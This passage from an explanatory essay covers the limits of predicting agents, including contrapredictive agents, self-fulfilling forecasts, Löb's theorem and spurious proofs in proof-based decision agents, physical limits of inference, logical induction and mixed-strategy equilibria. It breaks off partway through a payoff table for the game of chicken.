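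This seems to defeat Scriven's strongest claim, that a single agent could be unpredictable to every possible observer. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker claim that for every observer there could be some agent it can't predict, which still seriously limits what an observer can do with the agent's information. If the second rule is roughly right, an observer with the same information and computing power as the agent has to guess, because neither side finishes its calculation.

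### The paradox of predictability

If the observer has to announce its prediction, the agent needs hardly any computing power to make it wrong. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When you tell it which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Anyone who can write a very simple program could make one.

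In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, the laws and its state at one time fix everything that happens later, so this intelligence could apparently predict everything. But if it has to tell the box which light will flash, the box will flash the other one, and the prediction will be wrong even though the intelligence knows everything it should need to get it right. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

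In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst points out that this is a true paradox only if the intelligence and a working box could meet in this way. They can't, and he thinks the puzzle is to explain why. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) think the puzzle needs no special theory of what an observer can know. They imagine someone who says both that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast and that hearing this will make you choose not to have them. His statement contradicts itself, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

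The dispute bears on whether the observer of the box fails because it lacks some fact. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that an observer can fail without lacking any. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, explains their view with an example adapted from Richard Holton. At 11:59, an observer has to press a blue or a red button to predict which of two bulbs will light at noon. A simple circuit then lights the other bulb. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions couldn't affect anything inside it, could predict both the button and the bulb. The observer in the room could know just as much about the circuit, but would be wrong whichever button it pressed. Rummens and Cuypers concluded that determinism makes everything predictable from outside the universe, but not from inside it.

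Victor Gijsbers replied that being outside the universe wouldn't help. According to Takács, he argued that an outside observer would still need a method for calculating its predictions. If a device inside the universe could use the same method and then do the opposite of what it predicted, the outside observer would fail too. The program D made the forecaster H fail in the same way in the halting problem proof.

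In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that Gijsbers's example works but calls it artificial. He says that nothing is undecidable in other examples of the paradox. He also concedes that it is unclear what powers an observer outside the universe would have, and that philosophers should probably drop the idea of such an observer.

The bulb example doesn't need such an observer anyway. A bystander in the room who sees the blue button go down can predict that the red bulb will light. The bystander needs no more information than the first observer has, and the prediction succeeds only because the circuit doesn't respond to it.

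Ismael explains the paradox in two ways. She first argues that nothing inside the universe could know enough to be Laplace's intelligence, even if determinism is true. The laws fix the future only when combined with the state of the whole universe, and no list of facts, however long, implies that it is complete. For example, suppose the box is due to flash in an hour. A burst of radiation now half a light-hour away could damage it before then, and nobody near the box can know about the burst yet because nothing travels faster than light.

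Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier explanation, which is based on the view that laws of nature are only a summary of everything that ever happens. If so, what the box does tomorrow helps determine the laws, so an observer can't fully know them today.

Both of these explanations concern perfect knowledge of the universe, but predicting a simple box doesn't require such knowledge. Ismael's other explanation applies even to an observer who knows everything relevant about the box. The observer's prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the observer must predict its own prediction before it can predict the flash. Once it does, it has to change its prediction, and then change it again. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) likewise argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

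Ismael also uses this idea to criticise Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free. She argues that a faster way to learn their decisions would make no difference, because someone who learned what they were going to decide could then decide otherwise.

### Bob and the prediction machine

Askell (2019) applies the same reasoning to a person in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, as long as those people don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If someone tells him the probability that he'll do something is at least 0.5, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him it's lower, he does. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

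Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true. The first is that some process correctly predicts the outcome of every process. The second is that some process always does something other than what it receives as a prediction. The third is that the second process can use the first. People usually resolve such puzzles by giving up one of the first two assumptions. With the halting problem, they give up the perfect predictor. When a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before the grandfather has children, they give up the second assumption and conclude that something would stop him. In Bob's case it is more natural to give up the perfect predictor, because doing the opposite of what someone says isn't difficult.

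Askell calls the resulting claim "deliberation limits prediction". It is weaker than Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, because it allows agents to predict many of their own choices. Unlike Levi's claim, it also applies to observers, even when they have full information about the agent and the agent chooses without any randomness.

The claim is less secure when Bob is predicting himself. Between deciding to act and acting, he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction, and he then can't defy it. Askell also questions Joyce's view that agents shouldn't treat the probability of an act as a reason for doing it. Bob enjoys defying predictions, so it makes sense for him to consider them.

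### Predictions that only an onlooker can believe

Bob defies predictions because he likes to. The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that a prediction can also fail simply because the agent believes it.

Takács describes a 1967 lecture in which MacKay supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. A computer could then predict what a person will do from complete data about their brain and surroundings, as long as collecting the data doesn't disturb the brain. But believing the prediction would change the person's brain, so the computer's data would be out of date.

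Suppose a computer predicts that a student who is worried about tomorrow's exam will revise all evening and pass. The researchers believe the prediction but don't tell him, and it comes true. If he had believed it too, he would have stopped worrying and gone to a party, making it false even though he had no wish to prove anyone wrong. If he had heard the prediction and rejected it, he would have been mistaken, because he would have kept worrying and revised.

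Scriven thought MacKay's argument limits what an agent can believe, while his own limits what an observer can infer. He disagreed with MacKay's further conclusion that there is no single true account of what the agent will do. Scriven seems right, because it was true all along that the student would revise, even though he would have done something else if he had believed it.

Takács extends the argument to people who predict themselves. In the example, a computer correctly works out Peter's future decision from the state of his brain, and Peter reads the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the computer has to start again from the new state, and reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that this process can never give Peter an up-to-date prediction. But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he reads that he will take the train, he may be glad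 and take it. Whether he can rely on the prediction depends on how he reacts to it.

### Announcements that come true

An observer who knows how the agent will react to a prediction could look for one that will be true once the agent has heard it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in the same year, worked out when such a prediction exists. They were replying to the worry that social scientists can't publish correct forecasts, because people who hear them will change what they do.

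Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their argument. Let P be the value that a forecaster announces, and let R(P) be the value that results when people hear it. A correct announcement is a number P* for which

R(P*) = P*

This is called a fixed point of R, and Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that one must exist if R is continuous (has no sudden jumps) and stays within fixed limits.

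For a single probability, we can see why without the theorem. If the observer announces 0, the resulting probability can't be lower, so R(P) − P is at least 0. If the observer announces 1, the resulting probability can't be higher, so R(P) − P is at most 0. If R has no jumps, the difference must be 0 for some P from 0 to 1.

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an agent act with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. If the observer announces 0.9, the probability falls to 0.36. If the observer announces 0.36 instead, it rises to 0.684. To find the announcement that comes true, we solve

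p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

Although the agent tends to resist predictions, the observer can tell it the true probability of its choice. The observer may still predict the choice poorly. An announcement of 0.5625 gives an expected Brier score of about 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 for predicting a coin toss.

The observer may even score better by announcing a different probability. Its expected Brier score is lowest when it announces about 0.545, although the agent would then act with a probability of about 0.573. A proper score rewards honesty only when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers this problem for AI systems whose forecasts influence the world.

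No fixed point exists for Bob because his probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 when the announced probability reaches 0.5. He acts if the announced probability is below 0.5 and refuses if it is 0.5 or more. An observer who announces 0.5 knows for certain that Bob will refuse, but gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the observer announced 0 to match what it knew, Bob would act and the score would be 1.

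Scriven thought that a contrapredictive agent could defeat statistical predictions as easily as exact ones. If an observer predicts that the agent will choose from one half of its options r% of the time, the agent can choose from that half (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails if r is 50, because the agent then does what the observer predicted. The agent would do better to follow Bob's rule, always choosing from that half if r is below 50 and never doing so otherwise.

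Scriven's stronger objection to Simon, who had applied the argument to election forecasts, was that voters may react suddenly when a forecast changes the expected winner. Suppose a candidate has 55% of the vote, but supporters who make up 10% of the electorate will desert her if she is forecast to win. Any forecast above 50% reduces her share to 45%, and any other forecast leaves it at 55%, so no announcement is correct. If the deserters made up only 3% of the electorate, the forecaster could announce 52% and be right.

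Even if a correct announcement exists, Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the agent in our example reacted half as strongly, it would act with probability 0.9 − 0.3p, and the correct announcement would be about 0.69. An observer who didn't know this and announced 0.5625 would make the true probability about 0.73.

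Economists have disagreed about how often correct public forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies there may be no statistically correct public forecast, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where a public forecast would defeat itself, at least one correct forecast is possible.

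An announcement can also make a choice easier to predict. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and customers who empty their bank accounts because they expect others to do so are trackers. An observer who says nothing may be unable to tell whether nervous customers will start a run on a bank. If the customers all believe whatever the observer announces, the observer can correctly predict either a run or no run, but only because the announcement determines what happens.

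### Who can defy a prediction, and does secrecy help?

Scriven's argument doesn't cover everyone who hears a prediction. He accepts that an observer can often predict what a compulsive or a rationally benevolent person will do, even if that person knows the prediction. Even an agent who enjoys surprising people may have stronger reasons to do what the observer expects. If surprising the observer is worth 2 to the umbrella agent, it will defy any prediction when the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the chance is 0.05, leaving the umbrella is worth 9.5 and carrying it is worth at most 8, including the 2 for surprise, so the observer can correctly announce that the agent will leave it.

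Keeping the prediction secret helps if the agent can't work it out. In Takács's example, someone predicts how Jacob will vote and posts him the prediction in a letter, which he opens only after voting. Jacob can't rebel against a prediction he doesn't know. But Scriven's agent could rebel even against a sealed prediction, because it has all the information used to make the prediction and enough time to work it out. To prevent this, the observer has to keep some of its information secret or have enough extra computing power to finish the calculation when the agent can't.

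An observer might know about a habit that the agent has overlooked, as the observer watching Garfield does. Scriven replies that what one observer can learn, another can too, so the agent could employ observers to study its own behavior.

The agent can also go wrong by overestimating what the observer knows. Suppose the umbrella agent believes that the observer has seen a new forecast of heavy rain and will predict "carry". The agent leaves the umbrella behind to make that prediction wrong. But the observer has seen only the old forecast and has predicted "leave", so the observer is right.

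If the agent makes no such mistake and can work out everything the observer can, it can't foresee its own choice from their shared information either, and can find out only by deciding. If it could foresee its choice, the observer could do so in the same way, and the agent would then do something else.

Rummens points out that when an observer acts on a secret prediction, the agent may discover it from the observer's behavior, as the driver did when the insurer turned him down. Scriven advised an observer with secret data about an opponent to save the data until using them could bring a very large gain, because using them would make later predictions less likely to succeed.

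## Can an observer prove what an agent cannot prove about itself?

Scriven's agent can't foresee its choice because it wants to surprise the observer. Logicians have described another agent that wants only money and still can't prove what it will do. An observer who makes one extra assumption can prove what that agent will do.

The agent in this section is a program that chooses by proving theorems. It has its own source code and a full description of its situation, and it searches for proofs of statements such as "if I do this, I will get $10". All its proofs use one fixed set of axioms and rules, which we can call S. An example of S is Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

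### Taking $5 instead of $10

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though we might expect no such proof to exist.

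This happens because logicians count an "if-then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true simply because it doesn't take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S can prove P.
2. The agent then finds a proof that the $5 is better, so it takes the $5.
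3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

We haven't yet shown that P is provable. But the argument uses only the agent's program and the facts of the situation, so S can prove its conclusion. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that whenever a system like S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So S proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

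Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid but useless for judging what the $10 is worth.

An article in Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms of the formal system S are true, then everything S proves is true, so "if P is provable in S, then P is true" holds for every statement P. But S can prove that conditional only when it can also prove P itself.

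The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose S can prove "if P is provable, then P".

1. If L is provable, S can prove "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L means.
2. If L is provable, S can also prove that it is, by checking the proof.
3. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by our assumption P is then true.
4. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P". But that is L, so L is provable.
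5. S can check that proof of L too, and P follows.

The lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* give three conditions that a system must meet for such reasoning to work, and Peano arithmetic meets them.

An observer who knows only the agent's goal and options would predict, as Newell's method suggests, that the agent will take the $10. That prediction would be wrong. An observer who has read the program can predict that the agent will take the $5, but so can the agent, because once S proves P, it can also prove that the agent will take the $5. So far, the observer has no advantage, and the agent's knowledge of itself has cost it $5.

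If the agent instead acts on the first values it can prove for the two bills, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, because there is a short proof of what each bill is worth. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that a long calculation before the larger payment would lengthen the proof of the true values and barely lengthen the spurious one.

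Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found a way to predict agents that know their own search order. Suppose the agent tries possible payments for each bill in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and breaks ties in favour of the $10. His result implies that it takes the $5 only if the first payment it tries for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first payment it tries for the $5 bill. For example, it takes the $5 if it starts with $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, but it takes the $10 if it starts with $0 for both.

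Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. If an agent is certain it won't take the $10, the usual formula for the expected value of taking it divides by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that would take the path on the right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. This agent can calculate the value of going right, but it expects to be insane if it does, so the right-hand path looks terrible to it however good the path is.

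### A rule against knowing too much

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing its options, the agent checks each act in turn to see whether S proves that the agent won't do it. If the agent finds such a proof, it does that act at once. Nesov and Slepnev call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds no such proof for any act, it looks for proofs of what each act is worth and picks the best.

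The agent can be sure that no proof exists only if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Nobody could build this agent, but we can still work out what it would do.

Suppose it checks the $5 first.

1. Suppose S proves that the agent won't take the $5.
2. By its rule, the agent takes the $5.
3. S can follow this reasoning, so it also proves that the agent takes the $5.
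4. S has now proved a contradiction.

So if S is consistent, it can't prove that the agent won't take the $5. It can't prove that the agent will take the $10 either, since taking the $10 means leaving the $5.

An observer who assumes that S is consistent can predict that the agent will take the $10. The agent finds no proof that it won't take the $5, so it moves on to the $10. If S proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent takes it at once. Otherwise, the agent compares the two bills. S can prove that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10. If S could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could prove that the agent won't take the $10, which contradicts the assumption that no such proof exists in this case. The same reasoning rules out a false value for the $5. The agent therefore compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10 in this case too.

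The agent can't prove this in S because S can't prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem with P as "0 = 1". S is consistent exactly when "0 = 1" isn't provable in S, which amounts to "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1". If S could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1.

The observer sometimes has to assume more than the consistency of S. If the agent checks the $10 first, the consistency of S rules out a proof that the agent won't take the $10, but not a proof that it won't take the $5. A reader's proof in the comments on Slepnev's post implies that the observer must then also assume that S would stay consistent if we added its consistency as an axiom.

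If the agent used this stronger system for its own search, the rule would apply to the new system, and the agent still couldn't prove its choice. But the agent could use the stronger system for a separate calculation that it ignores when choosing, and then predict its choice exactly as the observer does. The observer's advantage therefore comes from reasoning that can't affect the choice.

Many formal theories of knowledge assume an agent knows that whatever it knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these theories are inconsistent if the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, like L. The agent would know "if I know P, then P" for every P, so by Löb's theorem it would know every P, including false ones. According to the paper, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on such a theory. The paper proposes two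 replacements that avoid the problem.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents that know their search order, only a search that works like Nesov's rule guarantees the best choice in every case. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its program. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule "a hack" that hides the puzzle of what it means to suppose that an agent does something it won't do.

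An observer can avoid that puzzle by imagining a different agent in the same situation and seeing what that agent would get. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can't do this as easily, because it has to work out which parts of the world depend on its own choice.

### A bonus for being irrational

An agent can get into a similar loop without proving any theorems. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) describes a puzzle in which Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

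Taking both boxes is normally rational, so Adam considers taking only one to earn the bonus. But if that would earn him $110, it is the rational choice, and he won't get the bonus. Taking both boxes then seems irrational, so perhaps that will earn the bonus, and the argument starts again.

Gaifman concludes that Adam should ignore the promise and take both boxes. In his view, an agent's reasons for an act can refer to the act, but not to the agent's choosing it. The exception is when the agent wants to show someone else what it has chosen, such as by meeting a friend at the airport to show affection. Whether Adam is choosing rationally is a fact about his choosing, so he should leave it out of his reasons.

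Gaifman tests this with a version in which Mr Z rewards Adam for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and rightly expects the bonus, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take them. If the second box were stuck, paying someone $11 to open it for the $10 inside would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

An observer has no such restriction and can reason that Adam is rational, will take both boxes and won't get the bonus for irrationality. If Adam took one box on a whim, Mr Z would owe him the $100. The promise has a clear meaning for everyone except Adam while he is choosing. Gaifman compares this to G. E. Moore's paradox, in which anyone but Moore can sensibly say, "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore doesn't believe it."

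Gaifman applies the same rule to predictions. Clive asks Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises her $500 in interest. Cassandra, who is good at predicting people, warns Eve not to lend the money but also predicts that she will.

| Outcome of lending | Utility to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
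| Clive never repays | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On Eve's own probabilities, lending is worth 8.9 and refusing is worth 0. But she gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 because of Cassandra's good record, which reduces the value of lending to −0.86, so Eve should refuse. If she refuses, though, Cassandra has made a false prediction and deserves less weight. At a weight of 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. But then Cassandra was right and deserves more weight, so Eve should refuse.

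Unlike Scriven's agent, Eve doesn't want to prove anyone wrong. Gaifman advises her to use Cassandra's warning about Clive, ignore the prediction about herself, and refuse. She can count the failed prediction against Cassandra next time. This breaks the loop, but Eve has to set aside evidence that any onlooker could use. Gaifman sees his rule as support for Levi's view that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their current choices, so people who reject that view will probably reject the rule too.

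Gaifman does allow an agent to accept some predictions. Suppose you have settled your preferences and estimates, and only a slow calculation remains. If a friend who calculates faster tells you the answer, you can act on it without finishing the calculation. He thinks that you had already chosen when you decided to do whatever the calculation favoured.

### What no observer inside the world can do

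In 1995, the physicist Thomas Breuer published a theorem about an observer that is part of the system it observes. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the observer has to use its own state to record what it finds. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, it can't tell them apart. Breuer showed that at least one such pair always exists.

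Suppose an observer's memory has ten on-off switches, and the rest of the room has another ten. The memory has 1,024 possible states, but the whole room has over a million, so the observer can't have a different memory state for each state of the room. The theorem assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same. It doesn't depend on how fast or clever the observer is.

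An agent's knowledge of itself is also limited because the part that monitors the agent is smaller than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An outside observer with a larger memory could distinguish states that the agent confuses. But *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out, for a similar result, that a second observer's knowledge of itself is limited in the same way.

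Breuer's theorem rarely matters for predicting a choice, though, because the observer doesn't need every detail. A single switch can record whether a commuter will take the train or the car, for example.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) studied "inference devices", such as a computer together with the scientist who uses it. A device's setup includes its program, its data and a yes-or-no question, and its conclusion is its answer. To infer something, the device must have, for each relevant question, a setup that guarantees a correct answer whatever else happens in the universe.

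Wolpert proved that every device fails to infer something. For example, no device can correctly answer "Will this device's answer be no?" Yes and no would both be wrong, however the device was programmed. This is another diagonal argument, and it holds under any laws of physics and however powerful the device is.

He also proved that two devices can't each infer the other if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. For example, if Ann sets her device to answer "Will Ben's device answer yes?" and Ben sets his to answer "Will Ann's device answer no?", the two devices can't both be right.

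- If Ann's device answers yes and is right, Ben's also answers yes. But then Ben's is wrong, because Ann's didn't answer no.
- If Ann's device answers no and is right, Ben's also answers no. But then Ben's is wrong, because Ann's did answer no.

At least one device must therefore be wrong. This argument may not apply if setting up one device restricts how the other can be set up. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a similar result that holds even when one setup restricts the other. It shows that no two devices can "strongly infer" each other, where strong inference means that one device can also fix the other's setup.

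These results allow one device to infer another as long as the second can't also infer the first. Wolpert also proved that for anything we might want to predict, some possible device can infer it. This fits Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven that an agent who is unpredictable to one observer may be predictable to another.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Most of these results concern proof or guaranteed correctness, but a forecaster can do well without either. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, including statements about what a program will do.

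Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability a reasoner assigns to a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner adjusts its prices every day as it proves more theorems. They require that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount, and they proved that a computer program can meet this requirement.

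For example, suppose each calculation in a sequence produces a digit from 0 to 9, and no fast method can find a pattern in the digits. The reasoner's probability that the next digit is 7 will approach 1/10, because traders could otherwise profit from the difference. If a fast method can find a pattern, the reasoner eventually learns it and can predict results long before calculating them.

The reasoner can also use this method on statements about itself. It learns roughly what probabilities it currently assigns, and it can become almost certain that S has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length. This gives it part of what the observer of the $10 choice had to assume, although it never becomes certain that S has no contradiction at all.

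Logical induction can also handle self-defeating predictions. Suppose an agent defies its own forecasts as Bob defies other people's, acting each day only if its probability of acting that day is below 0.5. The agent's probabilities will converge to 0.5, and no fast trader can exploit the tiny differences that determine whether it acts. This avoids the paradox, but the agent ends up predicting its own actions no better than it could predict a coin toss.

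An agent can therefore assign sensible probabilities to its options before it has finished working out which it will choose. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, with no stated limit on how long the agent must wait. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is also far too slow to use. Nor does the method ensure that the agent knows what would happen if it did something it almost never does. If it is nearly sure it won't take the $10, its estimate of what would follow from taking it may stay badly wrong.

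One remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like Nesov's, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its choice does something else. They warn that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a habitual one. A security guard who steals once on a random impulse may get away with it, but an employer who foresees that an applicant would steal regularly won't hire them.

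Logical induction gives the agent no advantage over an observer who has a copy of its program. The observer can use the same method to assign the same probabilities, and with a faster computer it may finish calculating the agent's choice while the agent still has only a probability.

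## Can rational players predict one another?

An observer with a fast enough computer can work out an agent's choice before the agent does, as long as the agent isn't also working out what the observer will do. In a game, players have to choose their own acts and predict each other's, so each player is both an agent and an observer.

### Matching pennies

In the simplest game of this kind, Rowena and Colin each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it.

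| | Colin shows heads | Colin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena shows heads | Rowena wins 1 | Colin wins 1 |
| Rowena shows tails | Colin wins 1 | Rowena wins 1 |

Rowena wins if she shows the same side as Colin, so her choice amounts to a prediction of his. Like Scriven's contrapredictive agent, Colin wants to make that prediction wrong, but only because he wins money if it is.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side.

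Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) point out in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if rational players all know one another's choices, each choice must be a best reply to the others, so the choices form an equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite choices, so Rowena and Colin can't both be rational and both know what the other will do.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which pick among acts with fixed probabilities. If Colin plays heads with probability q, Rowena can expect to win

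Heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

She does better with heads if q is above 1/2 and with tails if it is below. At exactly 1/2, both are worth 0. The same reasoning applies to Colin, so the only equilibrium is for each of them to play heads with probability 1/2.

An observer who knew the rules and payoffs and had watched a thousand earlier rounds would still guess Colin's choice correctly only half the time on average. If Rowena had any information that let her guess better, she could use it to win. For example, if Colin played heads 60% of the time, she could play heads every time and win an average of 0.2 per round. If Colin chooses by tossing a coin, he can't predict his choice before the coin lands either.

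The figure of one half depends on the payoffs. Suppose two heads are worth 3 to Rowena instead of 1, and nothing else changes. She is now indifferent between heads and tails when 3q − (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, so q = 1/3. At equilibrium, Colin plays tails two thirds of the time, and an observer who always guesses tails will be right two thirds of the time. Rowena can't profit from this, because heads and tails are both worth 1/3 to her. Colin's behaviour has changed even though his payoffs haven't, so an observer needs to know Rowena's payoffs to predict him.

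### Where the randomness comes from

If heads and tails are worth the same to Rowena, it isn't obvious why she should toss a coin instead of just playing heads. The classical answer, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that tossing a coin conceals her choice. Suppose Colin discovers her strategy with probability r before he chooses. If she plans to play heads, he will play tails whenever he finds out, so she loses r on average. If she plans to toss a coin, finding out won't help him.

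But people often choose without tossing anything. In 1973, Harsanyi explained how their choices could seem random to everyone else and still each have a definite reason. In his model, each player has small likes and dislikes that the others can't see. For example, Rowena and Colin might each get a private bonus for playing heads, which is equally likely to be any amount from −0.1 to 0.1. If Rowena expects Colin to play heads half the time, she plays heads if her bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. Colin can't see her bonus, so to him she is equally likely to play either. Colin chooses the same way, so both players' expectations are correct.

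This works even if most people prefer heads. If the bonuses range from −0.05 to 0.15, three quarters of players have a positive bonus. But if Colin played heads three quarters of the time, Rowena would gain far more from matching him than from any bonus. In equilibrium, she plays heads about 51% of the time and he plays it about 49%. As the bonuses shrink, both figures approach 50%. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all games arise in this way from small, independent differences in payoffs.

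On this account, Rowena's private bonus is like the unseen part of a commuter's utility in McFadden's model. She can predict her own choice perfectly once she knows her bonus and what to expect of Colin, while Colin's average Brier score can be no better than about 0.25. An outside observer who secretly learned her bonus could predict her choice as well as she can. But if Colin learned it and she knew he had, he couldn't rely on it, because she would stop following her taste for heads once he began to exploit it.

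*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's idea with the classical one. In its model, each player's private information is an estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out that player's mixed strategy. A player's equilibrium mixture then reflects both deliberate randomisation and the opponent's uncertainty about that estimate.

In Aumann and Brandenburger's account, Rowena chooses a side, and the mixture describes Colin's uncertainty about which one. This account needs neither coins nor private bonuses. They call the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' acts a conjecture. They prove that if two players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational and know each other's conjectures, then those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

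We can see why by supposing that Colin thinks Rowena has a 0.7 chance of playing heads.

1. Colin knows that Rowena is rational and thinks she might play either side, so both sides must be equally good for her.
2. This is true only if she gives him a 1/2 chance of playing heads.
3. She then thinks he might play either side too. But she knows that he is rational and that he expects heads from her with probability 0.7, so she should be certain that he will play tails.

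This is a contradiction, and the players can avoid it only if both conjectures are 1/2.

Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a car showroom to show how one person can know another's conjecture. A customer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics show, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not realise that she knows, but the theorem for two players doesn't require him to.

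With three players, the conditions for equilibrium are more demanding. In another example from Aumann and Brandenburger, Matt watches Rowena and Colin play matching pennies and can either take a certain payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. At the only Nash equilibrium, a match has a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But suppose Matt thinks the coins have a 3/4 chance of matching. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players may still agree that each coin, on its own, is equally likely to show either side. Everyone is rational and knows what the others think, yet they aren't at an equilibrium. To rule this out, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's conjectures.

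They also assume that players know their own acts, and consider this almost self-evident if an act is a conscious choice. If Rowena has chosen heads, she knows it, so a probability of 1/2 describes only Colin's uncertainty about her choice.

### An observer who puts probabilities on everything

Levi thought that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own current choices. Some game theorists went further and held that nobody should assign probabilities to the choices of rational players. Aumann's (1987) *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* instead describes a game from the point of view of an outside observer, for whom the players' choices are as uncertain as the weather. Each possible state of the world in his model specifies everything anyone might be unsure about, including what each player does. Players learn some facts about the actual state, including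 their own choices.

Some people object that this leaves the players no freedom, because the state of the world already contains their choices. Aumann replies that the players can choose whatever they want, and that the observer doesn't know in advance what they will choose.

He proves that if all the players start from the same prior and each is rational in every possible state, the observer's probabilities for their acts form a correlated equilibrium. In this more general kind of equilibrium, the players' acts can depend on related information. He illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is Rowena's payoff and the second is Colin's.

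| | Colin swerves | Colin drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Rowena drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

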